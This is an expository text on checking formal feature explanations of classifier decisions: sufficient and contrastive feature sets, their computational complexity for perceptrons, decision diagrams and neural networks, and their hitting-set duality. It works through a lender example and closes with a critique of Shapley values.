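# Checking a Supplied Explanation of a Neural Network's Decision, and Proving That Features Are Relevant

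## What a feature explanation claims and what it means to check one

A feature explanation is a statement about which parts of an input determined a model's decision. For example, a bank might reject a loan application and tell the applicant that the decision was based on income and length of employment. Researchers in explainable AI have built many methods for producing such lists of features. The recipient usually did not help build the model and cannot inspect it, but still has to decide whether to believe the explanation. The word of whoever supplies the explanation is weak evidence, because the method may have erred or the supplier may prefer a presentable reason to the real one.

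Whether anyone can check the list depends on what it means. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP give each feature an importance score, but we can't infer from a high score for income what the model would do if the employment record were different. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, contrast such scores with explanations that state which features, at which values, are enough to produce the output. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal that lets a machine reject papers. An author learns that a paper was rejected because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. This explanation means that any paper with both faults would be rejected, whatever its content, so a single accepted paper with both would disprove it.

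Explanations do fail in this way. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation of a bank loan decision that was consistent with both a declined application and an approved one. It is therefore false as a statement of what was enough for the decision, though it might still have some value as a list of what the model used.

### Classifiers, completions and sufficient sets

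A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input with *n* features and returns a class. Barceló and colleagues keep to yes/no features and two classes, which makes the definitions short without losing much. An instance *x* is one particular input, the one whose classification needs explaining. Now pick a set *S* of features and hold them at the values they have in *x*. Every full input that results from filling in the remaining features, in any way at all, is a completion of *S*. The set *S* is sufficient for *x* if

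*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every completion *z* of *S*.

Barceló and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason. Marques-Silva calls it a weak abductive explanation and drops the word "weak" when every feature in the set is needed.

Under this definition, a set of features can be sufficient for a decision that is wrong or unfair, because sufficiency concerns only the model's behavior. Sufficiency also depends on which completions are allowed. With yes/no features, it is natural to allow all of them, including combinations that no real applicant would present. For numerical features, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows only completions within a chosen distance of the original input. A smaller distance makes sufficiency easier to achieve but less informative, so a recipient needs to know the permitted range as well as the list of features.

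To illustrate the definition, suppose a lender's model takes four yes/no features with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1. It adds up the weights of the features that are present and accepts the application if the total is at least 3. An applicant with the first three features but not the fourth is the instance (1,1,1,0). The total is 4, so the model accepts the application.

Suppose one explanation of the acceptance consists of features 1 and 2, and another consists of features 2 and 3. Each leaves two features free and so has four completions, few enough to try by hand.

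| Features held fixed | Completion | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | (1,1,0,0) | 3 | accept |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0,1) | 4 | accept |
| {1,2} | (1,1,1,0) | 4 | accept |
| {1,2} | (1,1,1,1) | 5 | accept |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1,0) | 2 | refuse |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1,1) | 3 | accept |
| {2,3} | (1,1,1,0) | 4 | accept |
| {2,3} | (1,1,1,1) | 5 | accept |

So {1,2} is sufficient and {2,3} is not. The completion (0,1,1,0) is a counterexample: it keeps features 2 and 3 as they were, and the model refuses it. (Seen from the other side, letting features 1 and 4 change can change the output, which makes {1,4} a contrastive set.)

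Trying every completion quickly becomes infeasible. A set that leaves *k* yes/no features free has 2^*k* completions, which is about a trillion for *k* = 40. Random sampling can easily miss a rare counterexample. If exactly one of those trillion completions changes the output, a million random tries have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. A long run of agreeing samples is evidence that counterexamples are rare, which may be all the recipient wants, but it does not prove sufficiency, which requires that there be none.

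The lender's model can be checked without the whole table. All its weights are positive, so the completion most likely to be refused sets every free feature to 0, and one addition gives its total. That total is still 3 with {1,2} fixed, and it is 2 with {2,3} fixed. The lender's model is a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its features with a threshold, and Barceló and colleagues show that the same idea works for every perceptron. They also prove that checking is coNP-complete for neural networks with hidden layers, which have no such easy worst case.

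### Checking a set, finding one, and finding a small one

People speak loosely of "computing an explanation", and the phrase covers several tasks of very different difficulty.

Checking starts with a set that somebody else has supplied and asks only whether it is sufficient. This is the recipient's task.

Finding a sufficient set is trivial, because the set of all features is always sufficient. Its only completion is the instance itself. A bank could truthfully explain any decision by citing the entire application form, but that would tell the applicant little. Researchers therefore ask for sufficient sets with no superfluous features.

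A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. In the example, {1,2,3} is sufficient but not subset-minimal, because it remains sufficient without feature 3. The set {1,2} is subset-minimal, because feature 1 alone guarantees a total of only 2 and feature 2 alone guarantees only 1. The set {1,3} is also subset-minimal. One decision can therefore have several correct explanations, and feature 2 belongs to one of them even though the acceptance doesn't depend on it being included.

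To test whether a sufficient set is subset-minimal, it is enough to remove its features one at a time, as Marques-Silva points out. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves fewer completions, so the set stays sufficient. Therefore, if a set fails after losing one feature, it also fails after losing that feature and others. The same fact gives a way to find a subset-minimal set, which Refaeli and colleagues describe as the usual method for neural networks. The method starts with all the features, tries removing each in turn, and leaves a feature out if the rest still pass the check. For the lender's applicant, trying the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 removes 4 and 3 and leaves {1,2}. The procedure needs one check per feature, so its running time depends mainly on how long each check takes.

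Explanations can contain redundant features even when people regard the model as transparent. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes/no tests, trained on tic-tac-toe positions. For one position, the path through the tree tests five squares, but the contents of two of them, the top-right and bottom-right corners, are enough to determine the output. An explanation that listed every square on the path would therefore include three that are unnecessary.

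The remaining task is to find a smallest sufficient set, meaning one with the fewest features. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but some subset-minimal sets are larger. Suppose a second applicant to the same lender has all four features, so the instance is (1,1,1,1). The set {1,2} is sufficient as before. The set {2,3,4} is also sufficient, because it guarantees a total of 3, and it is subset-minimal, because dropping any one of its features lowers that total to 2. If the removal procedure tries feature 1 first, it drops that feature and ends at {2,3,4}. Refaeli and colleagues note this dependence on the order of removal. Removing features from {2,3,4} can never produce {1,2}, so guaranteeing the smallest size requires ruling out every smaller set, including those that are not subsets of the set found.

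For a perceptron there is again a shortcut, which Barceló and colleagues prove correct. The shortcut is to rank the features by how much each pushes towards the actual output, then count how many, starting from the top, are enough. In the lender's case, feature 1 ranks first, features 2 and 3 tie for second, and two features are enough. A fixed ranking can mislead when features interact, as they do in a neural network, because how useful one feature is then depends on which others are in the set.

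### What the complexity classes mean here

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Here, the input is the model, the instance and any proposed set of features together. The classes that matter for explanations are easiest to recognise by the form of the question.

P is the class of yes/no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Checking a supplied set of features for a perceptron is in P.

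NP is the class of "is there" questions whose yes answers have a short certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. "Short" means that the certificate's length is also bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. One such question is whether there is a completion of {2,3} that the lender's model refuses. The certificate is (0,1,1,0), and confirming it takes one run of the model. It doesn't matter whether the certificate was found by a year of searching or a lucky guess. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the familiar comparison with Sudoku, where solving the puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds.

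coNP is the mirror image, the class of "for all" questions whose *no* answers have a short certificate. Sufficiency is such a question: do all completions get the same output? One counterexample settles the matter against the set. When the set really is sufficient there is no single input to point to, and the obvious evidence, a list of all the completions with their outputs, is far too long. Particular models can still allow something shorter. For the lender's perceptron, the remark that 2 + 1 reaches the threshold and that no weight is negative is a perfectly good certificate of sufficiency. What is missing is a form of short certificate that works for every neural network.

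A critic can refute an explanation with a single input on which it fails, but a recipient who wants to rely on the explanation needs assurance that it holds for every input, including those that nobody has tried.

A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Whether P and NP differ is still an open question, as Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity. Most computer scientists believe that they do. Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ either, and such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, one could answer any coNP question in polynomial time by answering its opposite and swapping yes for no, so all three classes would coincide.

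Hardness in this sense does not specify a running time, though many older texts use "NP-hard" as shorthand for "takes exponential time". The usual support for that reading was the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a standard form. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new bound, which grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for any such *c* but faster than any polynomial. The hardness results for explanations still stand because they do not depend on the hypothesis.

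Under the usual assumptions, a hardness theorem rules out a method that is fast on every model and every instance, but methods can still be fast on many of them, including typical cases. Practical solvers for logical formulas use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, and according to Marques-Silva they routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never compete with these solvers.

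Finding a smallest sufficient set leads to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p"), whose questions have the form "is there a choice such that for all". Here, the question is whether there is a set of at most *k* features such that all its completions get the same output. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes this as guessing a set and then asking an oracle, an imaginary helper that answers coNP questions in a single step, whether the set is sufficient. Even a correct guess must be checked, and the check can itself be hard. Barceló and colleagues show that for decision trees the check is in P, so a small sufficient set serves as its own certificate. The question is then NP-complete, so finding a small set remains hard even though each candidate is easy to check.

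#P (read "sharp-P") is the class of counting problems attached to NP. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions. For example, the lender's model accepts three of the four completions of {2,3}, so if all completions are equally likely, the precision of {2,3} with respect to the model's output is 3/4. An exact count also answers the "is there" and "for all" questions, since a set is sufficient exactly when the number of disagreeing completions is zero. Toda's theorem, restated in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that anyone who could compute #P functions efficiently could also efficiently solve every problem in P, NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ, and in all the further levels that come from adding more alternations of "there is" and "for all". Nobody knows whether all #P functions have polynomial-time algorithms.

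### Proof by conversation

An interactive proof lets the verifier question the prover instead of only reading a certificate. The prover may have unlimited computing power and need not be trusted. The verifier has only polynomial time but can toss coins and choose questions at random. In a standard illustration, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or not on the toss of a coin, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times running is below one in a million. Completeness means that a helpful prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get a false claim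 accepted except with small probability. The verifier accepts some risk of error, but more rounds can make it as small as desired. Interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This result appears in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) as the equation IP = PSPACE. Since PSPACE contains all of coNP and Σ₂ᵖ, a polynomial-time verifier can in principle become convinced that a feature set is sufficient for a large neural network without any short certificate, provided that someone is able and willing to do the prover's work.

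## Why checking a feature set is coNP-complete for neural networks

Barceló and colleagues call the recipient's task CheckSufficientReason. The task is to decide, given a model, an instance *x* and a set *S* of features, whether *S* is sufficient for *x*. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the standard neural networks with layers of hidden units between input and output.

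Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function relu(*t*) = max(0, *t*), which replaces negative numbers with 0. The output unit also computes a weighted sum plus a bias, but returns 1 if the result is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

### The proof

The problem is in coNP because a counterexample is a short certificate for a *no* answer. It is *n* bits long, and a checker can confirm it by checking that it matches *x* on the features in *S* and running the network on it once.

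The problem is also as hard as any in coNP. Barceló and colleagues prove this using Boolean formulas, which combine true/false variables with AND, OR and NOT. A formula is a tautology if it is true whatever values its variables take, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete. The proof converts any formula, in polynomial time, into a checking problem with the same answer. A fast checker for networks would therefore give a fast way to recognize tautologies, and so to solve every problem in coNP.

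The conversion writes true as 1 and false as 0 and replaces each logical operation with relu units:

- NOT *a* becomes relu(1 − *a*).
- AND of *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ becomes relu(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ − (*m* − 1)).
- OR of *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ becomes relu(1 − relu(1 − *a*₁ − … − *a*ₘ)).

In the AND unit, the sum reaches *m* only when all the inputs are 1, which leaves 1 after the subtraction. Otherwise the result is 0 or negative, and relu makes it 0. The OR formula combines AND and NOT, because "at least one is true" means the same as "not all are false". When its inputs are 0 or 1, each gate returns exactly 0 or 1, so its output can serve as an input to the next gate.

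The construction then converts the result into a network of the standard shape. It inserts units that pass a value on unchanged wherever that value has to skip a layer, and it adds a connection with weight 0 wherever the standard shape requires one that the formula lacks. The output unit receives 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the value of the whole formula, so on every yes/no input it returns 1 exactly when the formula is true. The finished network is only polynomially larger than the formula.

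Now run this network once on the instance in which every feature is 0. If the output is 0, the formula is false for those values, so it is not a tautology and there is nothing left to ask. If the output is 1, ask whether the *empty* set is sufficient for this instance. The empty set leaves every feature free, so its completions are all 2^*n* possible inputs. It is sufficient exactly when the network returns 1 on all of them, which is to say when the formula is a tautology. (Without the first run, the test would go wrong on formulas that are never true. Their networks also have a constant output, so the empty set is sufficient for them too.)

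The formula "(NOT *x*₁) OR *x*₂" gives a network that computes relu(1 − relu(1 − relu(1 − *x*₁) − *x*₂)) before the output unit. This value is 1 on (0,0), so the next question is whether the empty set is sufficient. The value is 0 on (1,0), the assignment that makes the formula false, so this input is a counterexample to the empty set's sufficiency. Replacing *x*₂ with *x*₁ gives the formula "(NOT *x*₁) OR *x*₁", for which the value is 1 on every input and the empty set is sufficient.

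Checking a feature set is hard even when the set isn't empty. This matters in practice because no bank would send an applicant an empty explanation, which would mean that the model accepts everybody. To build equally hard cases with any number of features, one can add inputs that the network ignores and put them in the set. The network doesn't have to be deep either, since Barceló and colleagues note that their hardness results already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

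### Decision diagrams and perceptrons

Barceló and colleagues asked whether complexity theory reflects the common belief that some models are easier to interpret than others. They compared neural networks with perceptrons and with free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may merge and no path tests the same feature twice. They studied the same four questions about each kind of model.

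| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most *k* features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many completions does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Checking a set for a decision diagram starts at the top of the diagram. The check follows the branch that matches the instance wherever the diagram tests a feature in the set, and both branches wherever it tests a free feature. The set is sufficient if all the endpoints reached have the same label. The work grows in proportion to the size of the diagram, even though the number of completions may be exponential.

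A perceptron is easy to check because each feature has a worst value that doesn't depend on the others. In the lender's model from the previous section, that value was always 0. In general, when the model has accepted the instance, the worst value is 0 for a feature with a positive weight and 1 for a feature with a negative weight. When the model has refused the instance, these values are reversed. Suppose the lender adds a fifth feature, a missed payment, with weight −2, and the applicant has never missed one. The set {1,2} was sufficient before, but its worst completion now lacks features 3 and 4 and has a missed payment, so the total is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and the model refuses it. The set {1,2,5} is sufficient because it also fixes feature 5 at 0, which brings the worst total back to 3.

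This shortcut fails for networks with hidden units, because the worst value of one feature can depend on the value of another. Consider a small network that accepts an input when two features are equal and rejects it when they differ. Two hidden units are enough, relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and relu(*x*₂ − *x*₁), because one of them is positive whenever the features differ. The worst value of *x*₁ is 1 if *x*₂ is 0, and 0 if *x*₂ is 1. A checker can try both combinations here, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features that interact in this way, and the theorem implies that no general shortcut exists unless P = NP.

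The perceptron's advantage depends on the question, as the last row of the table shows. To check whether a set is sufficient, we only need to find the worst completion. Counting all the completions that fall below the threshold is #P-complete, because it amounts to counting the ways to pack items of given weights into a knapsack. For perceptrons, counting is hard because the weights can be very large. A standard algorithm counts the completions quickly when the weights are whole numbers of modest size, but for multilayer networks counting remains #P-complete even with such weights.

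### From checking a set to finding one

A method for checking whether a set of features is sufficient can also be used to find a sufficient set. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, write out the removal procedure from the previous section as an algorithm, which considers each feature once and deletes it if the remaining features are still sufficient.

We run the algorithm on the lender's original four-feature model (weights 2, 1, 1 and 1, threshold 3) and the applicant (1,1,1,0), taking the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

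| Feature tried | Set to check | Lowest total of any completion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4} | 2 | keep feature 1 |
| 2 | {1,3,4} | 3 | delete feature 2 |
| 3 | {1,4} | 2 | keep feature 3 |
| 4 | {1,3} | 3 | delete feature 4 |

The algorithm ends at {1,3} after four checks. The reverse order gave {1,2} in the previous section.

The algorithm never needs to try removing a feature twice, because removing more features cannot make an insufficient set sufficient. An image with 784 pixels therefore takes 784 checks. For a neural network, each check is an instance of a coNP-complete problem, and the algorithm does little work beyond these checks.

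An algorithm could not avoid this difficulty by finding a subset-minimal set without doing any checks. Suppose a fast method could find such sets for neural networks. To test a formula, we would first confirm that the network built from it outputs 1 on the all-zero instance, then run the method on that network and instance. If the formula is a tautology, the empty set is sufficient and is the only subset-minimal set, because every other set contains features it could lose. If the formula is not a tautology, the empty set is not sufficient, so the method must return a nonempty set. The method would therefore give a fast way to decide whether a formula is a tautology, which the hardness theorem makes unlikely.

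Finding a smallest sufficient set is even harder. The deletion algorithm finds only one subset-minimal set, and Bassan and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of such sets grows like 2^*n*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. For example, suppose a model accepts an input when at least half of its features are present. If an input has all 20 features present, any 10 of them form a subset-minimal set, which makes 184,756 sets. These sets are all the same size, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm finds. When the sizes differ, finding a smallest one requires searching among the candidates, and for a neural network each candidate needs its own hard check.

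Barceló and colleagues prove that this combination is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, using a problem about formulas that Christopher Umans had already shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The formula is an OR of terms, each an AND of variables or their negations. The question is whether fixing at most *k* of the last term's variables, at the values that make that term true, is enough to make the whole formula true. They build a network from *k* + 1 copies of the formula joined with AND. The copies share the last term's variables, but each has its own version of every other variable. They then choose an instance that satisfies the last term and ask whether it has a sufficient set of at most *k* features. A single copy would not be enough, because the set could include variables from outside the last term. But a set of *k* features cannot include outside variables from all *k* + 1 copies, so in at least one copy the fixed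 variables from the last term must make the formula true by themselves, which is the condition in Umans's problem.

Under the usual assumptions, no method can be sure of finding the smallest set with a polynomial number of checks, even if each check is instant. Bassan and colleagues conclude that the task is infeasible even with neural network verifiers. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that it is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard only to guarantee a set within a factor of *n*^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest size, for any ε above zero, where *n* is the number of features. For 10,000 features, the square root of *n* is 100.

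Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than checking a given set because there are so many candidates, as a comparison in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* shows. Bassan and colleagues also study sets that are sufficient for every instance, rather than just one. They prove that a model whose output is not constant has exactly one subset-minimal set of this kind, so the deletion algorithm finds the smallest set whatever order it uses. For neural networks, this requirement reduces the complexity of finding the smallest set from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete. For perceptrons, however, checking a set is easy for one instance but coNP-complete for every instance, because the checker must determine whether *any* values of the fixed features bring the total close enough to the threshold for the free features to push it across.

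### Numerical features, reference values and realistic inputs

The original theorem assumes yes/no features and counts every combination of them as a completion. Later work has relaxed both assumptions, and most of the hardness results still hold.

With numerical features, proving membership in coNP takes some care, because a counterexample might involve numbers too long to write down. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* instead uses a certificate that records whether each relu unit's input is positive or negative. Once these signs are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. To prove hardness, the paper adds units that measure how far each feature is from being 0 or 1 and ensure that any input with an in-between value keeps the original class. Only yes/no completions can then be counterexamples,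 so the problem is as hard as it is with yes/no features.

The work extends this result to completions within a chosen distance of the instance. Its proof uses a distance greater than 1, so the permitted range includes both values of every yes/no feature. Rescaling the network's inputs fits the same construction into a narrower range, so limiting an explanation to a smaller distance does little to avoid the hardness result.

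Another way to weaken the claim is to stop requiring it to hold for every completion. Many practical methods set the free features to one reference value, called a baseline, such as a black pixel or a masked word. Checking a set then takes a single run of the network. Finding the smallest set is still NP-complete, because there are exponentially many sets to try. A set can also pass this check but fail for other completions. In the lender's model, suppose the baseline gives every free feature the value 1. Then the empty set passes for the applicant (1,1,1,0), because the only completion considered is (1,1,1,1), which the model accepts. With a baseline of 0, {1,2} passes and {2,3} fails, as they should, but only because 0 is the worst value for every feature of this model. For a neural network, nobody knows the worst completion in advance, and finding it means solving the original problem.

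A more principled change would be to keep the "for all" but apply it only to inputs that could really occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A set of pixels may determine the label for all images of those two digits but still fail the formal test, because some completion that contains part of a cat gets the other label. The paper therefore uses a second model to detect unrealistic completions and ignores them.

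Considering only realistic inputs makes for better explanations, but it can make them much harder to compute. Detecting realistic inputs is often harder than the original classification, so the detector may have to be a neural network even when the classifier is a simple tree. Amir and colleagues prove that the detector then determines the complexity, and finding a smallest sufficient set becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both decision diagrams and perceptrons. For example, a classifier might give one label to the instance and the other label to every other input. A set of features is then sufficient exactly when the detector rejects every other input that shares those features' values with the instance. Checking the set therefore means deciding whether an arbitrary neural network rejects all of those inputs. Some of this difficulty remains even when the classifier and the detector are both perceptrons.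 It is then NP-complete to decide whether changing at most *k* features can produce a realistic input with a different output, although this question is easy for a perceptron without a detector.

A trained detector also makes mistakes, so a set that passes the restricted check is guaranteed only for inputs that the detector classifies as realistic. Bassan and colleagues report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that absolute guarantees are often criticized for producing explanations too large to be informative. This criticism has led many researchers to require only that a set fix the output with high probability.

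### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a fast general checker only if P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers have seen this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt to settle whether P ≠ NP using a group of AI agents, which had produced hundreds of machine-checked lemmas within a day but no answer.

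A larger limitation is that the hard cases in the proof are logical formulas rewritten as networks, which were never trained on data and may be nothing like a bank's model. The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks are hard cases, and existing solvers do settle the question for some of them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the properties of a model that determine how hard it is to interpret in practice.

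Barceló and colleagues examine how a network's depth affects the difficulty of deciding whether changing a few features can change the output. Ordinary complexity classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones on this problem, so they use a finer theory that treats the number of changed features as small compared with the rest of the input. They also limit the precision of the weights. If a certain hierarchy of classes does not collapse, which is the kind of assumption standard in that theory, the problem is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result gives some support to the belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret, although it doesn't cover checking a supplied feature set.

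Checking a feature set can be hard in the worst case even for models that people often regard as self-explanatory, such as nearest-neighbour models, which classify an input by a majority vote among the *k* training examples closest to it. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, find that the difficulty depends on how the model measures distance. With straight-line distance, the points closer to one training example than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary. Linear programming can then search for a counterexample, and the check takes polynomial time for any fixed *k*. If distance is instead the sum of the differences in each feature, the boundaries bend. Checking is still in P when *k* = 1, but it is coNP-complete for every fixed odd *k* from 3 upwards. The same holds for yes/no features when distance is the number of features that differ.

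Finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard in all these settings, even with a single neighbour. However, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues used standard optimisation and logic solvers on NP-hard explanation problems for single-neighbour models, and obtained explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of training examples.

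## Contrastive explanations as counterexamples, and their duality with sufficient sets

One altered input is enough to prove that certain features could have changed a decision. Suppose the lender from the earlier sections tells the accepted applicant (1,1,1,0) that feature 1 could have changed the outcome, and supplies the input (0,1,1,0). The applicant checks that only feature 1 differs, then runs the model once. The total is 2, below the threshold of 3, so the decision changes to a refusal and the claim is proved. By contrast, the claim that features 1 and 2 *settle* the decision is about every completion, and nobody knows a short proof of such claims for neural networks in general.

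A set *Y* of features is contrastive for an instance *x* if some input *z* agrees with *x* on every feature outside *Y* and *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*). This *z* is a completion of the features outside *Y*, and it is a counterexample to the claim that those features are sufficient. So *Y* is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. As shown in the first section, {2,3} is not sufficient for this applicant, so {1,4} is contrastive. The altered input there, (0,1,1,0), doesn't change feature 4, so {1} alone is contrastive.

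### Checking a change, finding the smallest one, and proving it minimal

How hard a contrastive set is to check depends on whether the supplier includes the altered input. If so, the recipient compares the two inputs and runs the model once. If the supplier names only the features, the recipient has to search for an altered input, which is NP-complete for neural networks because it is the sufficiency check with the yes and no answers swapped. A supplier who has found a contrastive set usually has the altered input already, so the recipient loses nothing by requiring it.

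Finding the smallest change is NP-complete for neural networks, while finding a smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as the previous section's table showed. The first problem is easier because the altered input itself proves that a small change flips the decision, whereas a proposed sufficient set still needs a coNP check.

An altered input that changes the decision shows that a set of features is contrastive, but not that it is minimal. The set {2,3} is contrastive for the lender's applicant because the model refuses (1,0,0,0). To show that neither feature could be left out, one must show that changing feature 2 alone never leads to a refusal, and likewise for feature 3. This means showing that {1,3,4} and {1,2,4} are each sufficient. With yes/no features, the recipient can check this with two more runs of the model, and in general a contrastive set of *m* such features allows only 2^*m*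 alterations. Checking minimality becomes difficult when *m* is large or the features are numerical.

Proving that a change is the smallest possible takes more work, because smaller changes might involve other features. A recipient would have to run the model 307,720 times to confirm that no change of one or two pixels would flip the label of a black-and-white 784-pixel image. The number of runs grows rapidly with the size of the change.

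### Why each family of sets determines the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. It is minimal if removing any element stops it from being a hitting set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the subset-minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa.

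If a sufficient set *S* and a contrastive set *Y* had no feature in common, the altered input for *Y* would change the output while leaving all of *S* unchanged, which contradicts the sufficiency of *S*. So every sufficient set hits (shares a feature with) every contrastive set. If *S* is not sufficient, it has a counterexample, and the features that the counterexample changes form a contrastive set that *S* misses. Therefore a set is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets. Similarly, if *Y* is not contrastive, the features outside it form a sufficient set that *Y* misses, so a set is contrastive exactly when it hits every sufficient set.

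For the lender's applicant, changing feature 1 gives a total of 2. Changing feature 2 or feature 3 alone gives a total of 3, and changing both gives 2. Feature 4 is absent, so changing it only raises the total. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {1} and {2,3}.

| Minimal contrastive set | Altered input | Total | Shared with {1,2} | Shared with {1,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | (0,1,1,0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
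| {2,3} | (1,0,0,0) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A set that hits both {1} and {2,3} must contain feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. In the other direction, a set that hits both {1,2} and {1,3} must contain either feature 1 or both features 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2,3} again.

The theorem derives from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which concerns devices whose behavior contradicts their design. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given what the device did. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction. Reiter showed that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. Marques-Silva applies this theory to explanations by treating each feature as a component that "works" when it keeps its value from *x*, and supposing the model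 has returned some other output. A minimal conflict is then a minimal sufficient set, and a diagnosis is a minimal contrastive set.

Logicians later studied the same relationship in formulas that contradict themselves. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of conditions that produces the contradiction, but no longer does if any one of them is dropped. A minimal correction subset is a group whose removal resolves the contradiction, where removing only some of its conditions would not. Ignatiev and colleagues obtain their theorem from a contradictory formula, which states that the features have their values from *x* and that the output is not *f*(*x*). The feature values are the conditions that may be removed. This translation lets them reuse algorithms that other researchers had developed for such formulas over many years.

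The theorem covers only the case in which a change may lead to *any* other output. With three or more classes, an applicant may want to know which changes would lead to one particular class. A sufficient set has to block the changes that lead to every other class, so a hitting set for the changes that lead to just one of them need not be sufficient.

### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

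One decision can have many minimal sufficient sets, so a feature missing from the one the applicant receives may still belong to another. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. By the duality, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set.

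For the lender's applicant, feature 1 is necessary, features 2 and 3 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 4 is irrelevant. A feature that is irrelevant to one decision can still be necessary for another. The model uses feature 4, and it is necessary for the applicant (1,0,0,1), because the total falls from 3 to 2 without it.

A single altered input can prove that a feature is necessary. If changing feature 1 alone changes the output, then {1} is contrastive and every sufficient set must contain feature 1, even if nobody has found any of those sets. A small contrastive set can also prove relevance. The applicant can confirm that feature 3 is relevant with three runs, by checking that changing features 2 and 3 together changes the output but changing either one alone does not. Proving irrelevance is harder because it requires showing that no minimal contrastive set contains the feature.

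Marques-Silva uses these definitions to criticize Shapley values, the quantities from game theory that SHAP approximates when it scores features. One example is a model with four yes/no features that returns 1 on only three inputs, (0,1,1,1), (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,1). It returns 0 on the instance (1,1,1,1). Changing any one of the first three features changes that output, so {1,2,3} is the only minimal sufficient set and feature 4 is irrelevant. But feature 4 has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. The score does reflect something about the model, which can return 1 only when feature 4 is 1. However, someone who used the largest score to identify the most important feature for this instance would choose the only one that appears in no minimal explanation.

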